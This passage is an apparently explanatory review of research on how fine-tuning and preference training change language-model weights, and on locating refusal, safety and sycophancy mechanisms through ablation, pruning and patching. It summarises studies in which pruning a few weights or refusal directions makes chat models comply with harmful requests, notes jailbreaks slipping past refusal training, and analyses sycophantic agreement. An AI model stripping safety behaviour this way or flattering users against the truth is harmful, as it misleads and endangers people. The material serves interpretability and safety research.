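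They then retrained two models from their original starting points, freezing every weight that the first run had left unchanged. With DPO, 94.0% of the final weights matched those of the first run, and with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, 90.5% did. Average test scores were slightly higher than in the first run, rising from 40.3% to 41.9% with DPO and from 69.8% to 72.2% with PRIME.

These matches are partly guaranteed because the frozen weights agree by construction. If the first runs left about as many weights unchanged as the published DPO and PRIME models did (81% and 77%), the two versions agreed on roughly 68% and 59% of the weights that could differ. With a tolerance ten times looser, all the weights matched. But at the learning rate in these experiments, a weight needs about 200 full-size steps in one direction to exceed that tolerance, so many weights would probably have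 matched without any training.

### How small changes disappear in storage

Bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values is wider for large numbers than for small ones. Suppose the optimiser moves two weights by 0.000003 each, a typical Adam step in reinforcement learning.

| | Larger weight | Smaller weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value before the step | 0.010010 | 0.0001001 |
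| Gap to the next storable value | 0.000061 | 0.0000005 |
| Exact value after the step | 0.010013 | 0.0001031 |
| Stored value after the step | 0.010010 | 0.0001030 |
| Equal steps needed before the stored value changes | 11 | 1 |

Both weights moved equally far, but only the smaller one's stored value changed. In a 32-bit format, adjacent values near 0.01 are about a billionth apart, so both changes would be visible.

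Most training software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds it to 16 bits for each pass through the network. The small steps add up in the master copy until the larger weight's rounded value changes at the eleventh step. If the steps keep changing direction, that value may never change. Software that stores only a 16-bit copy discards each small step as it happens.

Rounding probably also explains why the normalisation weights hardly moved. Developers usually start them at 1, and a weight near 1 must move by about 0.004 before its stored value changes.

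The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used is too coarse for very small weights. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, even though more than a hundred other values can be stored between those two. In the model with the highest share of unchanged weights, a tolerance a thousand times stricter lowers that share from 96% to 72%.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one of 0.1%. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than that, so the test counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same. By this test, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The lower figures reflect both the better test and the different models examined. The two models with the most changed weights had been trained for unusually long.

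### Comparing 32-bit and 16-bit copies

When a weight looks unchanged in a stored 16-bit model, we cannot tell whether it received no gradient or moved too little to register. Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the unchanged weights in their PRIME run to a lack of gradient, reporting that about 72% of the model's weights were never updated and another 8% received updates that cancelled out.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the gradients themselves while training five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, yet about 99% of the rounded weights kept the same value. Most of this could be predicted from the sizes of the weights and of Adam's steps. A step is usually lost to rounding if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the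 weight, and that rule alone implies that 95% to 98% of weights will look unchanged after one step.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared different copies of the same 30-billion-weight model during reinforcement learning. The share of weights that changed in a single step depended almost entirely on the format:

| Format | Weights that changed in one step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
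| FP16 (16-bit, with more significant digits than bfloat16) | 2.4% |
| Bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

These figures are for one step, whereas the 36% to 92% is for whole training runs, in which many small steps add up.

If the sparsity comes from rounding, training entirely in 32 bits should remove it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tried this in *RL's Razor*. Their models performed identically, but the updates were not sparse, so the training did not depend on sparsity.

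How many weights SFT changes can also depend on the precision they are stored in. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned small models with the weights stored in bfloat16, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. When Altaf kept the weights in 32 bits, at most about one in 100,000 stayed the same.

Part of the contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT therefore comes from their learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT, and their own runs became unstable above about 0.000005. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate.

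In these experiments, the training signal reached nearly all the weights, rather than only a small part of the network, but it usually moved them too little to change their 16-bit values. The changes are still sparse for a developer who runs the model in bfloat16, because many of the rounded values are the same as before training.

### Do the same weights change in every run?

The same weights tend to change in different runs, whereas random rounding would scatter the visible changes differently each time. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They also compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that differed in seed, data and algorithm. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59% also changed under PRIME, compared with 23% expected by chance. Of the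 weights that PRIME changed, 33% also changed under DPO, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five reinforcement learning runs by different developers, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. In a middle layer, the average Jaccard index between runs was between 0.55 and 0.60 for every matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The chance level is high because the runs changed, on average, more than half of the weights. The shared changes formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the output matrix. In one run they followed over time, the stripes appeared early and stayed in place as more weights changed.

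One would expect stripes if the gradients were consistent across runs. Each weight's gradient is δᵢhⱼ, so a large output error δᵢ makes the gradients larger across row i, and a large input hⱼ makes them larger across column j.

But rounding can also make runs overlap, because every run from the same model starts with the same small weights. For example, half the weights might be small and half large. If each run visibly changes its own random 60% of the small weights and 10% of the large ones, it changes 35% of all weights. Two runs will then share about 53% of their changed weights, while the usual chance calculation predicts 35%, even though only rounding makes some weights more likely to change than others. That gap is not much smaller than the one Mukherjee and colleagues measured between seeds.

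Zhu and colleagues found that small weights were more likely than others to change. They argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation because the optimiser uses 32 bits, but this argument is weak, since their test compares weights after rounding to 16 bits. Their experiment with rotated attention matrices can't distinguish between the two explanations either, because the rotation changed both which entries were small and how gradients were distributed. The overlap would have fallen sharply in either case. A row of unusually small weights could also look like a stripe.

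The same ambiguity applies to weights that change repeatedly within a run. By the tenth step of one of Hu and colleagues' runs, about three-quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier step. This is far more than chance would produce, since ten steps that each change 0.6% of the weights can reach at most 6% of the model. Small weights would change repeatedly because almost any step moves them to a new storable value.

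Measurements that don't depend on rounding give better evidence for a stable location. Zhang and colleagues could predict many of the largest gradients from Fisher values, and training only the weights with the highest values produced most of the usual improvement. So training probably does favor certain weights, but the published overlap figures exaggerate how much. Matching the weights by size before calculating chance overlap would give a fairer estimate.

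Rounding also makes the success of the second training runs less surprising. The frozen weights were those whose stored values were the same before and after the first run. Throughout that run, the network had computed with nearly the same values for most of these weights, so freezing them prevented few changes that could affect its output.

### What "nearly full rank" leaves out

An update can use every available direction and still have most of its strength in a few of them. The strengths of a matrix's directions are called its singular values. Stable rank, which Altaf compared with simpler counts, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with one direction of strength 10 and 99 of strength 1 has a rank of 100, but its stable rank is (100 + 99) / 100, or about 2.

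Altaf measured both kinds of rank on updates to a model with half a billion weights, as a percentage of the maximum possible:

| Matrix | Directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 97.3% | 9.7% |
| DPO update | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| DPO update, half the preference labels swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% |
| Update from training on scrambled text | 94.1% | 4.2% |
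| Pretrained weights themselves | 97.6% | 17.8% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% |

The updates look almost like noise by the simple count but far more concentrated by stable rank. Both measures are correct, because each update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the weak ones together hold most of its energy. Rounding can increase the number of weak directions because it adds a little noise to every stored matrix.

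You can tell little about what a model learned from the shape of its weight update. Altaf swapped half the preference labels at random, which left nothing to learn from them, and the update had almost the same stable rank as one from real preferences. He could tell the two updates apart only by comparing the directions of the changes. He tested this on one model, with fairly weak preference training.

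He also found that subtracting the wrong published base model can give a plausible result. The SFT version of OLMo 2 1B did not come from the main published version of its base model, and the two had no measurable similarity. Their difference still had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% he found after locating the right starting point.

### Differences between layers and modules

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Almost every tensor (a stored block of weights, such as one matrix) changed. Only two of 339 tensors were identical in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of 291 were in Llama-3.1-8B. The updates could still be highly sparse, because a tensor counts as changed if even one of its weights differs.

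Yet each layer still closely resembled its original. Wang measured the cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged above 0.99 in all eight pairs. A similarity that high still leaves room for change, because an update at right angles to the original weights can have 14% of their size before the similarity drops to 0.99. The relative change ranged from 0.6% in a Mistral model to 15.6% in the smallest Llama. Longer specialised training had a much greater effect. In versions of Qwen2.5 further pretrained on code or mathematics, the similarity to the base model fell to between 0.53 and 0.75.

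In most of these models, the layers changed by similar amounts. Gemma-2-2B changed less evenly, by about 6% in its middle layers and about 2% in its last.

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compares the singular values of whole matrices before and after training. Except in the weakest directions, the values grew or shrank by nearly the same factor in every layer and every type of matrix. The one clear exception was the attention output matrix, which grew more than the other types in models trained to imitate long chains of reasoning. This near-uniform scaling is weak evidence that the updates themselves were uniform, since any sufficiently small update leaves the large singular values almost unchanged.

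These comparisons provide little evidence that MLP weights generally change more than attention weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in both. The chance levels that Zhu and colleagues report for their middle layer imply that the runs changed, on average, roughly 61% to 62% of the weights in the MLP matrices and 54% to 64% in the attention matrices. MLP matrices may still account for most of a model's total change because they are usually larger.

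*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of layers, used SFT to train 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion weights. The ten training datasets covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. The weights changed more towards the output end of the network, but the size of the change correlated most strongly with the model's improvement in layers about 60% of the way through the network, where the changes were smaller.

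At about the same depth, the model's internal representations of the training texts began to vary in more independent ways than before training. Harada and colleagues suggest that changes in the middle layers add to what the model can represent. Their correlation can't confirm this, because a dataset that suits a model could both improve its scores and change its middle layers without one causing the other.

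Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change nearly every matrix in nearly every layer, often by similar proportions. In some models and tasks, the amount of change rises or falls sharply from one end of the network to the other. In the orbital model, for example, the deeper layers changed at least five times as much as the first five, though the early layers also changed a little.

### Why weight differences don't reveal behaviour

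A large difference in weights can have no effect on a module's output. Wang shuffled the order of the 8,960 neurons in one MLP and rearranged the connecting weights to match. The output stayed the same, apart from tiny rounding errors, but the cosine similarity between the module's weights and those of the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Before-and-after comparisons are possible because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle neurons this way.

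Updates of equal size can also have very different effects. When Altaf replaced a real update with random noise of the same size, the model's accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 60% to 5%. The effective rank of its weights, another measure of how many directions a matrix uses, hardly changed.

The size of a layer's change can reveal little about its importance. In the smallest Llama in Wang's comparison, the layers changed by 12% to 17%. Wang gradually moved one layer at a time back to its original weights and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. For most layers, moving them back made no difference. For the last layer, the loss rose by as much as 2.76, which means the model gave the correct next token about one-sixteenth of its former probability on average.

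The choice of test matters too. Wang replaced all 28 layers of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with the base model's original layers, keeping only the instruction-tuned parts outside the layers. The model's scores on four tests of knowledge and common sense did not fall. The base model already had most of the abilities that those tests measure, and the tests cannot show whether the model would still refuse a harmful request.

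*RL's Razor* directly compares weight changes with a change in behaviour. The researchers trained a small network to recognise images of clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digits explained 96%. The same measure explained 71% in language models.

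Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, give a formula that shows what a subtraction of weights leaves out. Let F be a score for some behaviour, such as following an instruction. Copying a component's trained weights into the base model changes the score by approximately

Σ Δθᵢ · ∂F/∂θᵢ

where Δθᵢ is the change in each of the component's weights and ∂F/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the behaviour responds to that weight. Subtracting the two models gives only the first factor. In the hypothetical refusal model, copying either the courtesy weight or the detector would leave the refusal score unchanged, although the trained model cannot refuse without the detector.

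## Finding the layers, heads and neurons that safe behaviour depends on

The main ways to find the components that a behaviour depends on are ablation, pruning and activation patching. They need different controls and can prove different things.

### Ablation and pruning

In an ablation test of refusal, researchers record how often the model refuses a set of harmful requests, then zero one component's output and repeat the requests. If the model refuses less often, its refusals depended on that component. Researchers tested the refusal neurons in vision-language models this way.

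As a control, researchers should also ablate random components of the same size, because enough damage anywhere will stop a network from refusing. They should also test the ablated model on ordinary questions. Many studies count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so a model that produces only gibberish would look fully compliant.

Ablation can miss components that back each other up. Suppose two heads each add 1.2 to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score exceeds 1. If researchers ablate only one head, the score is still 1.2 and the model still refuses, so neither head seems to matter. Ablating both ends the refusals. Some training methods are designed to create this backup by spreading safety over more heads.

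Ablating billions of weights one at a time would take far too long. Pruning methods, which engineers developed to shrink networks, estimate the effect of removing each weight from its gradient. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used a score called SNIP:

score = average of |θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ|

where L is the loss on example answers, such as refusals. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the weight θᵢ were zero. A weight scores high if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it.

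In the hypothetical refusal model after training, the same product, with the refusal score in place of the loss, is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for the detector, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for the link, and 0 for the bypass and courtesy weights. These values agree with the ablation results, but they can't be added to predict the effect of removing several weights. Removing the detector and the link together lowers the refusal score by 1.2, not 2.4. Researchers therefore have to remove all the chosen weights at once and test the model again.

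If ablating or pruning a component makes a model behave less safely, the model's safe behaviour currently depends on that component. The test doesn't show whether safety training changed the component or whether the component also does other things.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces activity instead of removing it. Within one model, researchers start with two prompts that differ in a single respect and lead to different answers. They run the model on the source prompt and save the activity of one component. Then they run it on the target prompt, overwrite that component's activity with the saved version, and let the later layers finish the computation. They measure the share of the original answer that returns:

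recovery = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

where D is the logit of the source prompt's answer minus the logit of the target prompt's answer. If D is 4 on the source prompt, −2 on the target prompt and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or 50%.

Patching is more selective than ablation, which removes everything a component does. The two runs share most of their computation, so the patch mainly changes the part of the component's activity that responds to the difference between the prompts. Patching still needs controls. Copying a run's own activity back into it should change nothing, and copying activity from an unrelated run shows how much of an effect comes from disruption alone.

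Researchers can also patch between a base model and its aligned version. They give both models the same prompt and answer, then copy the aligned model's activity at one layer into the base model. If the base model then favours preferred answers more strongly, the copied activity carried something that training had added.

An effect from patching the residual stream after layer 8 may come from a change in an earlier layer, such as layer 2. The stream at that point contains the output of all eight layers, so copying it from the aligned model into the base model at every token creates a hybrid that uses the aligned model up to layer 8 and the base model from layer 9 onwards. To isolate one layer, researchers can compare patches at neighbouring layers or copy only that layer's weights, as Sun and colleagues did.

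### The findings of 2024

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a small language model, less toxic. They identified MLP value vectors that promote toxic words. After DPO, the model produced much less toxic text, but those vectors had hardly changed. Many small changes elsewhere had shifted the residual stream so that it seldom activated the neurons that add these vectors to it. When the researchers made these neurons easier to activate, the toxicity returned.

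Wei and colleagues looked for weights that are necessary for refusal but not for other abilities. They scored every weight of two Llama 2 chat models twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores from the 7-billion-weight model, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell from 58% to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. Guessing would give about 37.5%, because three of the tests have two options and three usually have four.

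They then selected the weights that scored high for safety but not for ordinary instructions. Removing these, less than 3% of the total, made the model comply with nearly all the harmful requests while its accuracy stayed above 50%. At 50%, the model would keep only about 60% of its original lead over guessing, so the method only partly separated safety from general ability. The researchers tried many pairs of cut-offs and reported the best trade-offs, so the 3% is one set of weights that works, and other sets might work too.

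The same study shows that finding information about harm inside a component isn't enough to establish that safe behaviour depends on it. For each attention head, Wei and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless instructions using only that head's output. The classifiers for more than half of the heads were over 95% accurate. Yet ablating the heads with the best classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the selected weights did, for the same loss in the model's general accuracy.

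Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), looked for a direction in the residual stream instead of a set of weights. They found one in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the average activity on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing activity along this direction sharply reduced refusals, and adding activity along it made the models refuse harmless requests. The two results together are stronger evidence than ablation alone, because damage to a model could stop it from refusing but is unlikely to make it start. Refusal may still depend on many weights, since weights in many layers can contribute to the same direction or respond to it.

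Jain and colleagues asked how training creates such a distinction. They built a small transformer and an artificial language in which a task and an object could each be harmless alone but unsafe together, as "design" and "bomb" are. Safety fine-tuning taught the model to give one fixed output for unsafe combinations. They then examined how fine-tuning had changed the MLP weights, mainly in the last two layers.

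The changes were small and mostly affected unsafe inputs, with almost no effect on safe ones. They pushed the MLP's activity in directions that the original weights had hardly used. As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. A single direction accounted for 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs and 12% among safe ones, which is consistent with one dominant refusal direction. Successful jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal training) produced activity close to that of safe inputs, so the changes had little effect on them.

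To test whether the update caused the refusals, Jain and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α before adding it to the original weights. Raising α from 0 to 1 moved the clusters apart. Raising it above 1 made the model trained with SFT more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its answers to safe inputs. These results show that the whole update has the expected effect, but not that the last two layers are responsible for it. When they checked their results on Llama models, they found similar clusters, but they were comparing pretrained models with chat models, which differ by instruction training as well as safety training.

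Li, Yao and colleagues, in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), located the distinction between harmful and normal requests in a small group of consecutive middle layers. They compared the model's activity on the two kinds of request, layer by layer, to find where it began to diverge. To help find the edges of the group, they scaled the weights in candidate groups of layers and counted how many harmless requests the model refused. They also proposed freezing these layers during later fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues saw the clearest clusters in deeper layers, but the two findings may be compatible, since later layers could enlarge a distinction that middle layers make.

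### Patching preference layers in Llama 3.2

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model. The test used 80 pairs of answers from one dataset, in which people had marked which answer in each pair was more helpful or less harmful. Patching the middle layers produced the largest increase in the log probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones, while patching early or late layers had little effect. Chaudhury concluded that alignment is concentrated in a bottleneck in the middle of the network.

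If the patches covered every token, it is strange that the effect is strong in the middle layers and weak at the last layer. A patch at the last layer leaves only the base model's final normalisation and output matrix in use, so the result should be close to the aligned model's own preference. The pattern would then mean that a model patched in the middle layers favours the preferred answers more than the aligned model does.

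The average gain at layer 9 was about 160 units of log probability, which seems too large to come from preference alone. Disruption from the patch is another possible cause. A patch that makes every token less likely lowers the total log probability of a long answer more than that of a short one, which can look like a preference for the short answer.

The supporting analyses are also ambiguous. Chaudhury fitted a regression that predicts the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activity at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative, so a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller patching effect. In another test, copying just four directions of the aligned model's activity at layer 9 reproduced the full effect. Chaudhury reports those directions' share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 98.6% in another. If the higher figure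 is right, the four directions capture nearly all of the variation at that layer, so it is unsurprising that copying them reproduces the effect.

The experiment therefore shows that activity from the aligned model's middle layers can strongly change the base model's preferences, but not that training mainly changed those layers. It also covers only one pair of models, and whether others have the same bottleneck is an open question.

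### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, compares a base and an aligned model under better controls. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option as the answer. They patched activity from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it.

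Any head that helps select an answer would show an effect in this test, so the researchers added a control. They made a third version of each question, with no opinion and with the letters of the correct option and a wrong one swapped. The model's answer then changes because the correct letter has changed, for example from D to B. A head that helps select answers should matter in both comparisons, while a head that carries the opinion should matter only in the first.

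In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered whether or not the user stated an opinion, and the sizes of their effects in the two cases had a correlation of 0.85. Several earlier heads mattered only when the user stated an opinion. Patching the four strongest of these cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Ablating one of them raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the user stated a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points when the user stated none. In Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

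These heads don't handle every kind of sycophancy. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, but only four were when the user asked "Are you sure?" In that case, a different set of heads seems to suppress the model's original answer.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the tests on the base version of the same model:

| | Answer-retrieval heads | Opinion heads |
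|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 9 | 7 |
| Correlation between effects in the two models | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Slope (aligned model's effects against base model's) | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Average effect of the aligned model's top ten, in the base model | 0.117 | 0.051 |
| Average effect of the same heads in the aligned model | 0.118 | 0.116 |

A slope of 1 means the heads had equally strong effects in both models. Training after the base stage therefore left answer retrieval almost unchanged and amplified heads that already carried stated opinions, so sycophancy did not require a new mechanism.

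The last two rows probably exaggerate the amplification. The researchers chose the ten opinion heads that were strongest in the aligned model, and some of those would look strong partly by chance. The slope uses all the early heads, so it avoids this problem. The two models also received slightly different prompts, because only the aligned model used a chat template.

The comparison doesn't show that training changed the opinion heads' own weights, because a head's effect can also grow when earlier layers send it a stronger signal or later layers respond more to its output. Copying only the heads' weights between the two models could distinguish these possibilities.

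### How the depth varies between models

The layer at which a behaviour becomes visible differs between model families. Chen and colleagues used the same patching test on three models and found that answer retrieval began just after layer 16 of 32 in Llama, layer 17 of 32 in Mistral and layer 27 of 42 in Gemma. That is about halfway through Llama and Mistral, and nearly two-thirds of the way through Gemma.

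In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after preference training. They measured how the activity rotates from one layer to the next. Training increased this rotation most around layer 30 in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, layer 20 in Llama 3.1 and layer 14 in Mistral. The increases were under 1% of the original values, and they describe the results as correlations rather than evidence of what causes aligned behaviour.

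They attribute the different depths to architecture, but Tülu 3 8B was trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so the two share an architecture, yet they peak ten layers apart. The Llama average is also misleading. Its standard deviation across prompts was 13.4 layers, whereas peaks spread evenly over all 32 layers would give only about 9. Many prompts must therefore peak near one end of the network or the other, and few can peak near layer 20.

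The training method can also matter. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models with six preference methods. They used linear classifiers to find the layer at which preferred and rejected answers were easiest to tell apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, this was layer 11 before preference training, layer 13 after DPO, and layer 24 after KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

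Another method, ORPO, moved the best layer to 25, but it also reduced the model's general quality score from 6.3 to 2.1, so the shift may be due to damage to the model. Sinha and colleagues trained only LoRA matrices in the attention modules and did no ablation or patching. Their classifiers, like those of Wei and colleagues, show where information can be read from the model, but not where the model uses it.

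### Can safety be separated from general ability?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five Llama and Qwen models and rejected the idea that safety has its own subspace, a set of directions in which safety training changes the weights and other training mostly doesn't. Some proposed defences assume that such a subspace exists and that developers could protect its directions or filter later updates through them.

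They subtracted each base model from its aligned version and ranked the directions of the difference by strength. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics, on harmful answers or on a mixture of the two, and kept only the part of each new update that lay along the strongest directions. As controls, they used directions chosen at random from the same difference and directions from a random matrix.

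If the strongest directions were specific to safety, they should contain more of a harmful update than of a mathematical one. They contained about the same share of both, and no more than the random directions did. However, the part of the update that lay along them had a greater effect on behaviour. Qwen 2.5 3B, fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful data, is typical:

| Part of the new update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
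|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.47 |
| Strongest half of the alignment directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| Random half of the alignment directions | 64% | 1.62 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 64% | 1.57 |
| All | 73% | 1.99 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions strongly affect behaviour in general and have no special connection to safety. Removing these directions from the mixed updates lowered both mathematics accuracy and harmfulness.

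There may be a weak connection. When half the directions were kept, the strongest ones preserved 41% to 45% of the increase in harmfulness in the three Qwen models, compared with 13% to 29% for random choices. Their advantage in mathematics was smaller, and it was absent in the largest model. The pattern is less consistent when more or fewer directions are kept, so this is only tentative evidence.

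The researchers also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. The harmful update overlapped more with the mathematical update than with the alignment update. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the harmful and mathematical updates both started from the same aligned model, and training runs that share a starting point tend to change the same weights whatever the data.

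The objection is compatible with localisation, because safe behaviour can depend heavily on a few components that also do other work. Wei and colleagues found that the weights with the highest safety scores were also essential for answering ordinary questions. But the objection does mean that the components safety training changed most are not necessarily specific to safety.

Ponkshe and colleagues go further and say that safety is not linearly separable in activity either. They compared the directions that activity occupies on mathematical prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not always overlap with each other more than with the mathematical prompts. But the overlap between two groups' subspaces doesn't show whether a line or plane can separate the groups. Suppose every harmful prompt gives an activity of about +1 along some direction and every harmless prompt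 gives about −1. The two groups occupy the same one-dimensional subspace, so they overlap completely, yet a threshold at zero separates them perfectly.

The measure is also insensitive to a single important direction. If activity on each kind of prompt occupies 100 directions and 99 are shared, the overlap is 99%, even if the remaining direction decides every refusal. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found could therefore exist in models with high overlap. Wei and colleagues trained accurate classifiers on single heads, which is direct evidence that harmful and harmless requests can be linearly separable.

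Wei and colleagues also partly separated safety from general ability using directions instead of individual weights. They found output directions that mattered for refusals and were at right angles to those that mattered for ordinary answers. After they removed a few of the refusal directions from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, it complied with 71% of harmful requests and kept its 58% accuracy on the multiple-choice tests. Those tests may miss other damage, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that no linear subspace is even mostly specific to safety.

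Wei and colleagues derived their directions from what the finished model computes when it refuses, while Ponkshe and colleagues derived theirs from how training had changed the weights. The negative result is strongest for the second approach, so a developer who filters later updates through the main directions of an alignment update should expect to lose useful learning along with harmful learning.

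## Controlled experiments on unlearning

Unlearning experiments can test directly whether it matters which weights training changes. Researchers can train several copies of one model with the same loss, data and number of steps, and vary only the mask, which selects the weights to update. Comparisons of published models rarely allow this control. Each experiment uses a forget set, containing what the model should lose, and a retain set, containing what it should keep.

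### Saliency masks and random masks

SalUn, an unlearning method published in 2024, uses the gradient to choose a mask. Before unlearning begins, it computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set and ranks the weights by its absolute size:

mᵢ = 1 if |∂L_forget/∂θᵢ| is among the k largest values, and 0 otherwise

Training can then change only the k weights marked 1. The reasoning is that a weight with a large gradient strongly affects the model's answers on the forget set, so it probably helps store what the model should forget.

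In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes, and then made it forget one class at a time. The loss rewarded random wrong labels for pictures of that class and correct labels for pictures of the other classes. One copy used SalUn's mask, which let half the weights change. A second used a random mask of the same size, and a third had no mask. A fourth used a mask based on diagonal Fisher values, the quantity in the Fisher bound.

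The model's accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero with the saliency mask, with the random mask and with no mask. The researchers then tested whether the network still represented the class internally. They averaged the activity just before the final classifier over five pictures of the class, and measured how often other pictures of the class fell closest to that average. For comparison, they ran the same test on a model retrained from scratch without the class and on an untrained network.

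| Model | Class recovered, CIFAR-10 | Class recovered, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of mask changed the result by less than one percentage point, and every version left the forgotten class far easier to recover than retraining did. Whichever mask was used, the model confused each forgotten class with the same wrong class. On CIFAR-100, the results varied too much between classes to show whether the choice of mask mattered.

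The researchers also trained a linear classifier to recognise the forgotten class from the network's activity. Its results were nearly identical for all the masks on both datasets. But this measure has little room to vary. On CIFAR-10, the classifier recognised 98.0% of the pictures from the forgotten class after SalUn and 91.8% in the retrained model, which was trained without that class. A linear classifier can learn a new class from features that the network developed for other classes, so its success is weak evidence that the network retained information about the forgotten class.

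### Why the masks made so little difference

Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to how the gradient was distributed across layers before they applied any mask. ResNet-18 has four main blocks of layers followed by a classifier. The last two blocks and the classifier had about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100, so every mask acted mainly on late layers. The gradient on the retained classes had a similar distribution, which suggests that this distribution comes from the trained network rather than the class to be forgotten.

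However, those late parts also contain about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights. The average squared gradient per weight was therefore no larger in the late parts than in the early ones, and a random mask would also select mostly late weights. A simpler explanation is that half the weights in every large layer can do what all of them can. The researchers also tried masks that allowed 10% to 70% of the weights to change, on three classes, and found no consistent advantage for saliency.

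The claim that SalUn picks much the same weights for every class is doubtful. On CIFAR-10, masks for different classes had an average Jaccard index of 0.397, compared with 0.333 by chance. This means two such masks share about 57% of their weights, while two random masks share 50%, so chance would produce most of the overlap. The masks might be specific to their classes or might just be noisy. Comparing masks made from different pictures of the same class would show which.

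### Forgetting without the late layers

In another experiment, Habbati and colleagues froze the fourth block and the classifier, which left a quarter of the weights trainable. In all 60 runs, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to 4% or lower. Changes to the early weights altered the activity that reached the frozen layers, which was enough to change the answer. A large gradient in the late layers therefore doesn't mean that forgetting has to happen there.

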